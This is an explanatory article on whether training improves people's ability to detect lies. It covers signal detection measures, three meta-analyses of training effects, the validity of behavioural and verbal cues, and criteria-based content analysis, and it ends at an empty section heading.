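# Effects of training people to detect deception

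## What lie-detection training is and how its effects are measured

Lie-detection training is instruction meant to make people better at telling lies from truthful statements. It covers judgments people make by watching, listening or reading, without a polygraph or other machine. Interest in it is largely practical, because police officers, customs officials, auditors and job interviewers all have to decide whom to believe. Jurors do too. Bond and DePaulo (2006) point out in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* that American courts leave the credibility of witnesses to jurors and instruct them to consider how a witness looks and speaks on the stand.

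Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, traces decades of training studies to the repeated finding that untrained people distinguish lies from truths at a rate close to chance. It is hard to establish whether a course improves on that rate, because people can catch more lies simply by calling more people liars. Much of the field's vocabulary is used to distinguish this effect from a real gain in skill.

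### The standard experiment

Almost all the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. The experimenter asks some people, called senders, to lie or tell the truth, and so knows which statements are lies. Other people, called judges, then watch, hear or read the statements and decide whether each one is a lie. For *Why Don't People Lie More?*, for instance, students at the University of California, San Diego each recorded one true and one false video about a news event, and the researchers rewarded online judges for telling them apart.

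In the typical study that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, each from a different sender, and a message lasted 52 seconds. The judges were mostly college students, and the senders were strangers to them. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the messages were lies. Only about 12% of the groups had a special incentive to be right.

This set-up leaves out much of how people catch lies in ordinary life, because the judge has to answer on the spot and cannot check anything. Bond and DePaulo note that when researchers ask people how they found out about a real lie, people rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They mention physical evidence or a third party, and the discovery often took days, weeks or months. So the experiment measures skill at reading a statement and its delivery, which most courses also set out to teach.

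A training experiment adds a step before the judging, in which researchers divide the judges at random and train some of them. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues assigned 90 people to three groups. One group learned to recognise micro-expressions, very brief facial movements that are supposed to reveal a hidden emotion. Another received bogus training, which teaches cues that the researchers know or believe to be uninformative, and the last received none. Everyone then judged five videos. The bogus group serves as a placebo, because any course on lying may make people more attentive or more suspicious. If researchers compared trained people only with untrained people, they would credit that effect to the content of the course.

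Most courses teach cues, meaning observable features of a statement or of behaviour that people think differ between lies and truths. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, distinguish these kinds of training:

- In feedback training, the trainer tells judges whether their answers were right.
- Training in nonverbal cues directs judges to what they can see, such as gestures and eye contact.
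- Training in vocal cues (Hauch and colleagues call them paraverbal) deals with how the voice sounds: its pitch, its speed, its pauses.
- Training in verbal content cues deals with what the sender says, for example how much detail an account contains.
- Multichannel training mixes cues from several of these sources.

### What untrained judges achieve

Bond and DePaulo supply the usual baseline. They gathered 206 documents covering 24,483 judges and excluded any group trained or instructed in how to spot deception. On average, these judges classified 54% of messages correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

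Most of the gap between the last two figures comes from a preference for answering "truth", rather than from being better at recognising honesty than lies. With equal numbers of lies and truths, these figures mean that judges answered "truth" about 57% of the time. Somebody who answered "truth" at that rate without looking at the messages would get 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies right. Real judges did about four percentage points better on each, so their skill is small and roughly the same for both.

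Levine, a communication researcher, defines truth bias as a tendency to believe or presume that other people are honest, whether or not they are, and measures it as the share of all messages that judges call honest. Lie bias is the opposite tendency. Levine (2014) argues that presuming honesty is useful because it makes communication efficient. Bond and DePaulo instead emphasize that people are reluctant to imply that a speaker is a liar, and add that senders contribute to the bias by trying to look honest. They also suspect that laboratory studies understate the bias, because experiments force people to consider whether a message is honest, while in daily life people accept much of what they hear without considering it.

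A truth bias makes overall accuracy depend on the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. On Bond and DePaulo's figures, equally skilled judges would be right about 60% of the time if hardly any statements were lies and about 48% of the time if nearly all were.

The bias also varies greatly between experiments, more than skill does. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they tended to recognise fewer of the truths (the correlation was −0.53), and Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mainly in how ready the judges were to say "lie". A high score on lies is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a training study that reports only that score can't show whether training improved skill or just made people readier to say "lie".

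### Separating skill from suspicion

The standard remedy is signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception and later applied to many tasks that require telling two kinds of thing apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection among the theory's uses, along with medical diagnosis and factory inspection.

One way to model lie detection is to suppose that each statement gives the judge a strong or weak impression of deceptiveness. Lies give a somewhat stronger impression on average, but impressions vary so much that many truths seem more deceptive than many lies. The judge answers "lie" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. A course can make lies and truths seem more different to the judge, lower the threshold, or both.

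To tell these apart, researchers need two numbers from each judge. The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, which is the same as lie accuracy. The false-alarm rate is the share of truths that the judge calls lies, or 100% minus truth accuracy. From these they calculate discrimination (d′, pronounced "d-prime") and response bias (c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

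The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell lies from truths, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive c means the judge leans towards "truth", and a negative c towards "lie". Bond and DePaulo found an average d′ of 0.24. Applying the second formula to their hit rate of 47% and false-alarm rate of 39% gives a c of about +0.18, which quantifies the truth bias.

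An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a trained and an untrained group each judge 100 lies and 100 truths, with these results:

| | Untrained group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Lies called lies (hits) | 40 | 69 |
| Truths called lies (false alarms) | 31 | 60 |
| Correct answers overall | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| d′ | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| c | +0.37 | −0.37 |

For the untrained group, z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.31) is −0.496, so d′, the difference between them, is 0.243, and c, minus half their sum, is 0.37. For the trained group, z(0.69) is 0.496 and z(0.60) is 0.253, so d′ is again 0.243 but c is −0.37. The trained group has become more suspicious but no better at telling lies from truths. The course provider could truthfully advertise that its graduates catch 69% of lies where other people catch 40%, but they also call 60 of every 100 honest senders liars, compared with 31 for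 the untrained group.

The proportion of lies in the test can also hide this. If 80% of the statements had been lies, the same two groups would have scored 46% and 63% overall, a seventeen-point gain with no improvement in discrimination.

Larger lie biases do occur, though the clearest recent case involves an AI system rather than a human judge. In one experiment described by MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news site, the system correctly classified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.21 and a c of about −0.97. Despite its high accuracy on lies, the system distinguished lies from truths only about as well as the average untrained person.

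Researchers disagree about how much the choice of measure matters. Bond and DePaulo found that percent correct and d′ ranked studies almost identically (a correlation of 0.988) and thought this should reassure researchers who had used percent correct. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a preprint that reanalyses fourteen experiments with 32,776 judgments, confirms the close match for accuracy but reports that the raw and signal-detection measures of bias diverge. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, argue that percent correct mixes skill with response tendencies and that analysing bias separately does not fix this.

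For training studies, the stricter view seems safer. The close match holds across ordinary experiments, in which half the messages are lies and the bias is mostly mild, but a course may produce a strong bias. A judge with no bias and a d′ of 1, which is far better than average, gets 69% right on an even mix of lies and truths. If a course moves c to −1 and leaves d′ unchanged, the score drops to 62%, and a reader who saw only the percentages would conclude that the course had damaged the judge's ability.

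The measure d′ is independent of bias only if judges' impressions of lies and of truths both follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful. Researchers can test it only if judges rate their confidence on a scale instead of just answering "lie" or "truth".

A more common problem arises when a judge gets every lie right, or none, because z of 1 or 0 is infinite. This will happen often with five videos per judge, as in the experiment by Jordan and colleagues. One common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of lies and to the number of truths, before calculating the rates. Zloteanu and Vuorre prefer a statistical model that estimates all judges and senders together and needs no such correction. It also accounts for senders who look dishonest whatever they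 say, a handful of whom can skew the results of a short test.

### Effect sizes and meta-analysis

Researchers measure the effect of training by comparing a trained group with an untrained one. Some studies report percent correct and others an average rating on a seven-point scale, so researchers convert the difference between groups into a common unit, the standardised effect size d. They subtract the untrained group's mean from the trained group's mean and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual judges' scores spread. Hedges' g is d with a slight reduction to correct for small samples, and it can be read the same way. If trained judges average 58% and untrained judges 54%, and the standard deviation is 12.5 points, then d is 0.32. Bond and DePaulo cite guidelines for social psychology under which 0.20 is small, 0.40 medium and 0.60 large.

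The symbol d can be confusing because it doesn't always measure an effect of training. Bond and DePaulo also report a d of about 0.40 for their untrained judges, but theirs is the difference in how honest truths and lies seem to the same people. d′ doesn't measure an effect of training either, although a researcher can compare the d′ of two groups and express the difference as a g.

An effect size also depends on the length of the test. Luck alone gives judges' scores a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points when they see 16 messages, compared with about 6 when they see 64. If judges' scores differed only by luck, the same four-point gain would be a d of 0.32 in the short test and 0.64 in the long one. Readers therefore also need the percentages to judge how much a course helps in practice.

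Readers also can't infer much about individuals from a difference between averages. Satchell, who writes about how deception researchers report results to practitioners, points out that even at a d of 3.00, which is enormous by the standards of psychology, the two distributions overlap by 13%. The same calculation for a d of 0.32 gives an overlap of about 87%, so many untrained people would outscore many trained ones.

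A single experiment of this size settles little, but there are many of them. Sternglanz, Morris and colleagues (2019), in *A Review of Meta-analyses About Deception Detection*, got 1,694 results when they searched one psychology database for "deception detection". A meta-analysis combines studies that address the same question. Researchers search for every study that meets rules fixed in advance, convert each result into an effect size, and average the effect sizes, normally giving more weight to more precise studies. They then test whether the results differ by more than chance would produce, and whether some feature of the studies, called a moderator, is associated with larger or smaller effects.

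Average accuracy in Bond and DePaulo's groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, and someone who read only the highest-scoring study might think that researchers had found a way to spot liars. Bond and DePaulo estimate that chance differences in which judges took part account for 45% of the variance between studies, and the extreme results come from studies with few judgments. Because journals may prefer striking results, they also looked for unpublished studies and found that accuracy was practically the same as in published ones.

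In a meta-analysis of 30 controlled studies of lie-detection training, 8 of them unpublished, Hauch and colleagues found that training improved accuracy by an average of about a third of a standard deviation. Their separate averages for lies and for truths are based on only 11 studies.

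## How large the average gain is

On average, trained judges get about four more statements right in every hundred than untrained judges do. This figure comes from three meta-analyses. All three found that training helps, with estimated effects ranging from a third to a half of a standard deviation.

### Three meta-analyses

*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) compares three meta-analyses of deception detection training. Frank and Feeley published the earliest in 2003. It covered 11 published studies, some of which tested several kinds of training, giving 20 comparisons between trained and untrained groups. Trained judges averaged 58% correct, compared with 54% for untrained judges. Frank and Feeley expressed the effect as a correlation of 0.20 between training and accuracy, which converts to a d of 0.41.

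Driskell's meta-analysis of 2012 drew on 16 published studies with 30 comparisons and 2,847 trainees. It produced the highest estimate, a d of 0.50.

Hauch and colleagues got the lowest estimate, a g of 0.331, from 30 studies with 3,614 participants. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.262 to 0.400. They searched databases and also asked researchers who had run training studies for more studies. Eight of the 30 are unpublished (two master's theses, a doctoral dissertation, a manuscript and four conference presentations). All 30 tested trained and untrained judges once, after the training. Six further studies tested both groups before and after, and their average gain was about 0.2.

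This evidence is older than its 2016 publication date. Hauch and colleagues last searched for studies in February 2011, and the experiments date from 1981 to 2011. Students were the judges in 25 of them and police or parole officers in only three. No later meta-analysis of lie-detection training seems to have appeared by late 2026. Researchers have pooled studies of related tasks, as in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), but spotting an AI-generated video differs from judging whether a real person is lying.

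### Why the estimates differ

Hauch and colleagues think both earlier estimates are too high, partly because of how they handle control groups. Suppose a study trains three groups in different ways and compares each with the same 30 untrained people. If those 30 happen to do badly, all three courses look more effective than they are. Frank and Feeley treated such comparisons as independent findings, and so did Driskell in the main analysis. That counts the same chance result three times, as if there were 90 untrained people instead of 30. Hauch and colleagues averaged the comparisons within each study, which reduced 55 comparisons to 30 results.

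Repeated counting does make an estimate look more precise than it is. It also gives extra weight to studies that tested several courses, but this raises the average only if those studies had unusually good results. Driskell acknowledged the problem in a note and repeated the analysis with one result per study, which gave a slightly higher estimate of 0.54. Hauch and colleagues object that this kind of pooling does not solve the problem, although they also average within studies, with adjusted weights.

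The studies that Driskell left out probably matter more. Hauch and colleagues found 13 relevant experiments, conducted between 1981 and 2009, that were missing from Driskell's set. Those 13 averaged a d of only 0.08, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.202). Judging from that p-value, they carry roughly a third of the weight in the full set of 30, which would put the average for the other 17 at about 0.45, close to Driskell's 0.50.

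Driskell included only published work, and Hauch and colleagues suspect that this inflated the result. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the eight unpublished studies they found averaged 0.202, well above 0.08. Some of the published experiments that Driskell missed probably had poor results too.

The two meta-analyses also conflict on whether the gain from training depends on the type of lie. Driskell found larger gains for lies about feelings and opinions than for lies about transgressions. Hauch and colleagues found no reliable difference in their larger meta-analysis. Their g was 0.301 for attitudes, 0.395 for personal experiences and 0.303 for observed or staged events such as mock crimes.

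The estimate of 0.33 is the best of the three because it covers the most studies. It may be slightly low because Hauch and colleagues entered an effect of zero whenever a study reported only that a difference was "nonsignificant".

### How much the studies vary

The average is not a good guide to how well the next course will work, because results varied widely across the 30 studies, from −0.672 to 1.424. In ten studies, the trained judges did worse than the untrained ones, and in two of those the difference was statistically significant.

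Even training in the same method has produced opposite results. Hauch and colleagues cite two experiments on the Reid Technique, an interrogation method popular in the United States. Trained judges did much worse than untrained judges in the experiment that used suspects in a mock crime (−0.672), but much better in the one that used interviews from actual theft cases (1.261).

The studies' results would vary somewhat by chance alone, because each study tests a limited number of people. Meta-analysts measure this variation with a statistic called Q, which would be about 29 for 30 studies that differed only by chance, but is 141.44 for these. The share of the variation that chance does not explain, called I², is (141.44 − 29) / 141.44, or 79.5%. By the usual rule of thumb, 75% or more is large.

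This much variation makes the published interval of 0.262 to 0.400 too narrow. Hauch and colleagues calculated it with a fixed-effect model, which assumes that training has one true effect and that studies misestimate it only because they have a limited number of participants. On that assumption, 3,614 people are enough to estimate the average precisely. But the courses differed in content, length and audience, so they are unlikely to have all had the same true effect. A random-effects model treats them as a sample of the courses that people might have tested, and it includes the added uncertainty in the average because another 30 courses would have had other effects. Hauch and colleagues say that they also ran random-effects models and reached comparable conclusions, and they offer the results on request.

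As a rough correction based on the published figures, the interval should be about 2.2 times as wide, because Q is 4.9 times what chance would produce and the square root of 4.9 is about 2.2. That gives a range of about 0.18 to 0.48, still clearly above zero.

Even the wider interval describes only the average effect of many courses, and someone designing a course also needs to know how much the effects vary. If the studies carry similar weight, the excess of Q over 29 implies that the true effects of individual courses have a standard deviation of about 0.38. If those effects also follow a bell curve centred on 0.33, roughly one course in five leaves its trainees worse at the task than no training would. This estimate comes from summary figures, but it fits the number of negative results.

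Differences in content explain some of the variation, since courses on what senders say did better than courses on how they look or sound. Results also differed between research teams. Four studies by Sporer, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, and his colleagues averaged 0.572. Eight by deTurck, Feeley or Levine averaged 0.285, and three from another set of researchers averaged −0.126. But Sporer's team taught judges to look for signs of truthfulness in all four of its studies, and only one other study in the set did so, which makes the effect of the team almost impossible to separate from the effect of the method.

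The choice of senders probably adds to the scatter. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, used data from 50 people who each answered eight questions, lying on half of them, and judged one another's answers. Accuracy varied more from sender to sender (a standard deviation of 8 percentage points) than from judge to judge (3 points). They then simulated thousands of smaller experiments by sampling from the 19,348 judgments, and concluded that experiments with too few senders risk producing findings that other researchers can't replicate.

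In a training experiment, the trained and untrained groups normally watch the same senders, so a set of unusually good liars lowers both groups' scores alike. The greater danger is that the cues taught in the course happen to work, or fail, with those particular senders. Levine describes an experiment with only two senders. Earlier research had linked four cues to lying, but in these two people three of the four indicated honesty, and judges who had learned the cues did worse than judges who had not. Such a result can look precise if enough judges took part, because meta-analysts usually weight studies by the number of judges rather than senders.

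### Published and unpublished studies

If journals prefer striking results, an average of published studies will be too high. Hauch and colleagues found an average g of 0.371 in the 22 published studies and 0.202 in the eight unpublished ones.

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042) only under the fixed-effect assumption. If the test allows for the actual scatter, in the same rough way as above, chance could easily produce a difference this large.

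Hauch and colleagues caution that the unpublished studies taught signs of truthfulness more often than the published ones did, so the two sets differ in content as well as in publication. Judging by their description, the unpublished studies that taught these signs must be the four by Sporer's team, which had some of the best results. The other four unpublished studies average close to zero. Four studies are too few to prove much, but among courses that teach people to spot lies, the gap between published and unpublished results looks wider than it does in the overall figures.

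Hauch and colleagues also used a method called trim and fill. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If small studies with poor results are scarce, the analyst assumes that some are missing, adds mirror images of the surplus good results and recalculates the average. This lowered the estimate only from 0.331 to 0.312, which is mildly reassuring. But the method is less reliable when the true effects differ as much as they do here, because factors other than missing studies can then make the scatter uneven. A cautious planner might therefore assume an effect nearer 0.2 than 0.33.

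### The gain in percentage points

To convert an effect size into percentage points, one needs the standard deviation of judges' scores. In the studies that Hauch and colleagues collected, judges assessed about 20 statements on average. If a judge has a 54% chance of getting each one right, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 20) = 0.111, or about 11 percentage points.

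Bond and DePaulo used the same kind of calculation for studies that did not report a standard deviation. Multiplying 11.1 by 0.331 gives a gain of 3.7 percentage points, from 54% to just under 58%. A trained judge would judge about one more statement correctly in every 27.

This assumes that judges' scores differ almost entirely because of luck, which seems to be true. In the data that Levine, Daiku and Masip analysed, each person made nearly 390 judgments, so luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The actual figure was 3. Frank and Feeley's results also fit the assumption, since a difference of four points and a d of 0.41 imply a standard deviation of about 10.

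The table uses the same arithmetic for the other estimates. The last column shows calculated gains for a test of 20 statements, not measured results.

| Estimate | Studies | Effect size | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and Feeley | 11 | 0.41 | 4.6 points |
| Driskell | 16 | 0.50 | 5.6 points |
| Hauch and colleagues, all studies | 30 | 0.331 | 3.7 points |
| Published studies only | 22 | 0.371 | 4.1 points |
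| Unpublished studies only | 8 | 0.202 | 2.3 points |
| All studies, after trim and fill | 30 | 0.312 | 3.5 points |

The wider interval, 0.18 to 0.48, corresponds to a gain of 2 to about 5 points. An effect of 0.331 would amount to 5.2 points on a test of ten statements and 2.6 points on a test of forty.

Levine puts the gain at four or five percentage points, which he compares to getting 12 out of 20 right instead of 11, and calls it "not particularly impressive". Hauch and colleagues find the result encouraging, given how poorly untrained people do. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Untrained judges beat guessing by only about four points, so training roughly doubles their advantage. But trained judges still misjudge about 42 of every 100 statements, which is far too many for anyone to rely on a single judgment. Part of the gain may not come from what the courses teach, because most of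 these studies compared training with no training rather than with a placebo course.

Frank and Feeley argued that the experiments may instead understate what training can do, because most senders in them have little to lose. People lying to the police or to customs officials have much more at stake, and might give themselves away more. There is little evidence on this. Hauch and colleagues found an average g of 0.510 in studies with highly motivated senders and 0.354 in studies that gave senders no special motivation. The difference was not statistically significant, and the highly motivated group included only four studies, with 241 participants in total.

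## Choosing which cues to teach

A course on cues can help only if the cues it teaches differ between lies and truths, and most of the behaviour that people associate with lying hardly differs between them. Courses that teach cues in what people say have the best average results so far. The reason is less clear, because most of these courses also taught signs of truth, and no other courses did.

### How much single cues differ

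DePaulo and colleagues published the most comprehensive meta-analysis of individual cues in 2003. Levine lists 26 cues from it that researchers had examined in at least ten studies. Only eight of them differed significantly between lies and truths. The table shows six of those eight, followed by three of the 18 that did not. In the table, d is the difference between lies and truths in standard deviations of the cue, and it is positive when lies contain more of the cue.

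| Cue | Studies | d | Correct judgments from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 | 56% |
| Uncertainty in words and voice | 10 | +0.30 | 56% |
| Vocal tension | 10 | +0.26 | 55% |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | +0.21 | 54% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 | 53% |
| Illustrators (gestures that accompany speech) | 16 | −0.14 | 53% |
| Length of the answer | 49 | −0.03 | 51% |
| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 | 50% |
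| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | 50% |

The last column gives the calculated accuracy of a judge who measures the cue exactly and sets the threshold halfway between the average lie and the average truth. If the cue follows a bell curve, this accuracy equals the share of the curve below d/2, ignoring the sign of d. For the cue "details", d/2 is 0.15 and the accuracy is 56%. Untrained judges get 54% right, so perfect use of the best of these cues would gain them two percentage points.

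Judges should be more accurate when they combine several cues. If the eight significant cues were independent, their combined d would be the square root of the sum of their squared ds, or 0.65, which would give an ideal judge an accuracy of 63%. The real figure is probably lower because the cues overlap. A tense voice, for example, tends to be high, and both qualities make a person seem nervous. Levine stresses that cues come in groups and that people respond to the whole demeanour. Courses that teach generally valid cues therefore have only a few percentage points to gain, and trained judges, who average 58%, have already made part of that gain.

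Eye contact is the easiest cue to leave out. Across 32 studies, liars and truth tellers made practically the same amount of eye contact, although people all over the world believe that liars avoid another person's gaze. Answer length is another cue to leave out. Hauch and colleagues found no real difference in length between the true statements in the training studies, which averaged 118 words, and the false ones, which averaged 115. Trainees can easily confuse length with detail, but detail means specific facts, and a long answer may contain very few.

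Cues tend to look weaker the more often researchers study them. A 1981 meta-analysis estimated the effect for pitch at 2.26, which would have made it an excellent cue to lying. By 2003 the estimate was 0.21, and in 2006 a smaller review put it at 0.18. Newer reviews are not always better, though. DePaulo and colleagues found no difference in hand movements across 29 studies with 951 senders, while a 2007 review reported a d of 0.38 from five studies with 308. A course designer who relied on the latest figure would teach hand movements on the weaker evidence. Hauch and colleagues add that some courses have told trainees to look for an increase in a behaviour that liars actually show less.

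### Weak cues matter more than wrong beliefs

Many courses assume that people judge badly because they believe in the wrong cues, and that correct information would fix this. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested this explanation against the alternative that good cues are too scarce. It used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which describes how people judge something they cannot observe directly. In this case, the judge sees the sender's honesty only through cues, as if through a lens.

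The model has two sides. One side concerns how well the cues predict whether the sender is lying, and the other concerns how well the same cues predict what the judge decides. Researchers can then calculate how closely the two predictions match. Leaving out a term for whatever judges pick up beyond the measured cues, the relation is:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (match) × (how well cues predict judgments)

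All four quantities are correlations, with a maximum of 1. Suppose the cues predict lying at 0.2 and judgments at 0.5, and the match is 0.9. Accuracy is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, or about 54.5% correct if half of the statements are lies and judges answer "lie" half of the time. A course that taught judges to use the cues in exactly the right proportions would raise the match to 1 and the percentage correct to 55%. If the cues were twice as informative, the percentage correct would rise to 59% without a course.

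These numbers are invented, but Hartwig and Bond's results resemble them in the way that matters for training. They found a very strong match between the behaviour that predicts lying and the behaviour that predicts judgments of lying. Across 66 cues in 153 samples, judges' decisions depended heavily on whether the sender seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). People's intuitive use of cues was better than their stated beliefs. They readily name eye contact when asked how they spot a liar, but its correlation with judgments was only −0.15.

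A lesson that debunks the myth about eye contact may therefore change what trainees say about lying more than how they judge it. Hartwig and Bond conclude that it is easier to improve lie detection by making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently than by telling judges which cues are valid. This supports better questioning but does not rule out cue training, since the match they found is an average across many studies and particular groups of judges may have worse habits. The match also explains why even accurate instruction tends to produce small gains.

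### Whether a set of cues works on new lies

*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), a later analysis by the same researchers, seems at first to contradict this. Hartwig and Bond collected 144 samples in which researchers had used two or more cues to predict statistically which messages were lies. The combined cues correlated 0.52 with actual lying. After a correction, Hartwig and Bond estimated that this method would classify 68% of new messages correctly, 14 percentage points better than untrained judges. If that much information is available, a course ought to be able to teach people to use some of it.

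The correction is necessary because researchers fit the equation to messages they already know to be true or false, and the weights that work best on those messages may work partly by luck. With one message from each of 64 senders (the average number), ten worthless cues would typically produce a combined correlation of about 0.4. Hartwig and Bond used a standard formula to estimate the correlation in new messages, which came to 0.42.

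This estimate may be too high. The formula uses the number of senders and the number of cues, and the paper's averages (64 senders and 10.6 cues) give about 0.24, or 60% correct. Replacing the number of senders with the average number of messages (about 187) gives a result close to Hartwig and Bond's, but several messages from one person are not independent evidence. Still, luck can't explain everything, because equations with more cues should then have fitted better, and they did not.

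Levine's more fundamental objection, which correcting for luck would not answer, is that different cues work in different studies. In 136 of the 144 samples, the combined correlation was at least 0.20, so nearly every study found cues that worked. The strongest single cue in a study correlated 0.43 with lying on average, equivalent to a d of 0.95, but no cue has an average effect near that size across studies. Levine also concludes that the same cue can point in opposite directions, as in the experiment with only two senders.

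One of his examples is an experiment that deTurck and Miller published in 1985, which he considers unusually realistic and well designed. In it, six cues distinguished lies from truths, including gestures, pauses and hesitation before answering, with effects between 0.72 and 1.18. The 2003 meta-analysis supported none of them at that strength. *Veracity judgement, not accuracy* (Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues, 2020) cites Luke's argument that selective publication and questionable research practices could explain the published findings on cues.

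The formula Hartwig and Bond used accounts for chance in which senders took part, but it assumes that new messages come from similar people in similar situations. Levine's objection concerns what happens when the people and the situation change, so both can be right. For example, cues drawn from recorded interviews at one insurance company might work reasonably well on next month's claimants but fail at a border crossing.

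Levine recommends that researchers develop cues on one set of lies and truths and test them on another before publishing. A course designer can do the same with recordings from the setting where trainees will work, if someone has independently verified which statements are true. Without such recordings, the long-run averages are the safest guide, though they support more modest expectations.

### How verbal content criteria work

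The best-known verbal criteria come from the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch's 1967 proposal that accounts of real experiences differ in quality and quantity from invented ones. In 1989, Steller and Köhnken turned this idea into a list of 19 criteria, known as criteria-based content analysis. The more criteria an account meets, the more likely it is to be true. Psychologists use the list as one part of a larger assessment that also covers how the interviewer obtained the statement.

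Johnson and Raye proposed reality monitoring in 1981 to explain how people tell their own memories of real events from imagined ones. Memories of real events tend to include more of what the person saw, heard and felt, and more about where and when it happened. Imagined ones tend to include more traces of thinking. Researchers later applied the same distinctions to other people's accounts, and Sporer combined both methods into one set of truth criteria.

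Here is an invented statement from somebody who reports a theft:

> I got to the café at about ten past four, because the bus had stopped at the bridge again. I put my bag on the chair by the window. The man at the next table kept rattling the ice in his glass, which annoyed me. He asked if the seat was free and I said, "No, it's my sister's." No, wait, I said it was my friend's. When I came back from the counter the bag was gone. He must have seen the laptop in it. I can't remember what he was wearing.

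A trained judge would go through it criterion by criterion.

| Criterion | Method | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | Content analysis | The events follow in order and fit together |
| Amount of detail | Content analysis | The bus, the bridge, the chair, the counter |
| Reported conversation | Content analysis | The question about the seat and the answer |
| Spontaneous correction | Content analysis | "No, wait, I said it was my friend's" |
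| Admitted gap in memory | Content analysis | "I can't remember what he was wearing" |
| Sights and sounds | Reality monitoring | The rattling ice |
| Place and time | Reality monitoring | "By the window", "about ten past four" |
| Feelings | Reality monitoring | "Which annoyed me" |
| Traces of thinking | Reality monitoring | "He must have seen the laptop in it" |

The first eight count towards truth and the last counts slightly against it, so on balance the judge would call this statement true. Some of the criteria are counterintuitive, since untrained people may well take a correction or a lapse of memory as a sign that the sender is making things up.

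The scoring has limits. A person who said only "I went to order, and when I came back somebody had taken my bag" would meet hardly any of the criteria but could be just as honest. A liar who had been in that café on another day could supply most of the details from memory. No fixed number of criteria makes a statement credible, so judges still have to set the threshold themselves.

The evidence for the individual criteria is fairly good for this field, but much of it comes from few studies. Hauch and colleagues report that in the 2003 meta-analysis, liars admitted gaps in memory less often (d = −0.42), corrected themselves less often (−0.29) and told less logically structured stories (−0.25), with only five or six studies behind each figure. The effect for sights and sounds was −0.17 across four studies and not statistically significant, though single studies by Vrij's team found much larger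 effects. Two of that team's studies gave opposite results for traces of thinking. If Levine is right that cues weaken as evidence accumulates, several of these estimates will shrink. The number of details is the exception, with an effect that was still −0.30 after 24 studies.

### Results of teaching different kinds of cue

Hauch and colleagues sorted the courses in their meta-analysis by content. The last column converts each effect into percentage points on a test of 20 statements, using the same method as for the overall average.

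| Content of the course | Studies | g | 95% interval | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal content cues | 7 | 0.653 | 0.471 to 0.835 | 7 points |
| Mixtures, some including feedback | 9 | 0.336 | 0.201 to 0.470 | 4 points |
| Nonverbal and vocal cues | 10 | 0.276 | 0.170 to 0.382 | 3 points |

Training in verbal content had more than twice the effect of training in how senders look and sound. Their intervals, like the one for the overall average, are too narrow, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

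A second analysis grouped the comparisons by what trainees learned. Verbal content again came first, with an effect of 0.517 across ten comparisons. Nonverbal cues alone produced an effect of 0.282, and nonverbal with vocal cues 0.213. Vocal cues alone had almost no effect (0.033), though only four experiments with 194 judges tested them. This is surprising because pitch and vocal tension are among the better cues. A likely reason is that judges cannot use them, since a rise in pitch of a fifth of a standard deviation is hard to notice, particularly in a stranger whose normal pitch the judge doesn't know.

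Bogus courses and bogus feedback had an average effect of 0.153 in five studies. That average is not significantly different from zero, and it falls to 0.032 without one unusual result. But if the placebo effect is 0.153, it would account for a good part of the gain from nonverbal training.

Ease of use may also explain why training in verbal cues did better than the validity of the cues alone would predict. Hartwig and Bond found that statistical equations built mainly on speech content predicted lying no better than those built on visible or vocal cues. Software can weigh measurements of all these cues equally well, but a person can find and point to a correction or a reported remark in a transcript much more easily than a small reduction in gestures.

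Even so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of verbal content. Five of the seven verbal courses taught people to recognise truths, and none of the nonverbal or mixed courses did. Any benefit of learning to recognise truths would therefore appear in the table as a benefit of verbal cues.

A shift towards answering "truth" can't explain the result, because untrained judges already lean that way and leaning further would not raise their overall accuracy. Looking for something that should be present, such as a reported conversation, may also be easier than looking for a sign of lying that most liars do not show.

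The two remaining verbal courses aimed to detect lies. Judging by the numbers of participants, they are the same two that used highly motivated senders, which had an average effect of 0.895. If so, verbal training can work without teaching people to recognise truth. But only two studies with 181 participants support that conclusion, and verbal courses have also failed. Trainees in one by Feeley and deTurck did worse than untrained judges, with an effect of −0.429. An experiment could test whether the aim of the course matters by teaching two groups the same verbal criteria, telling one that their presence suggests truth and the other that their absence suggests lying.

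### Training in facial expressions and emotions

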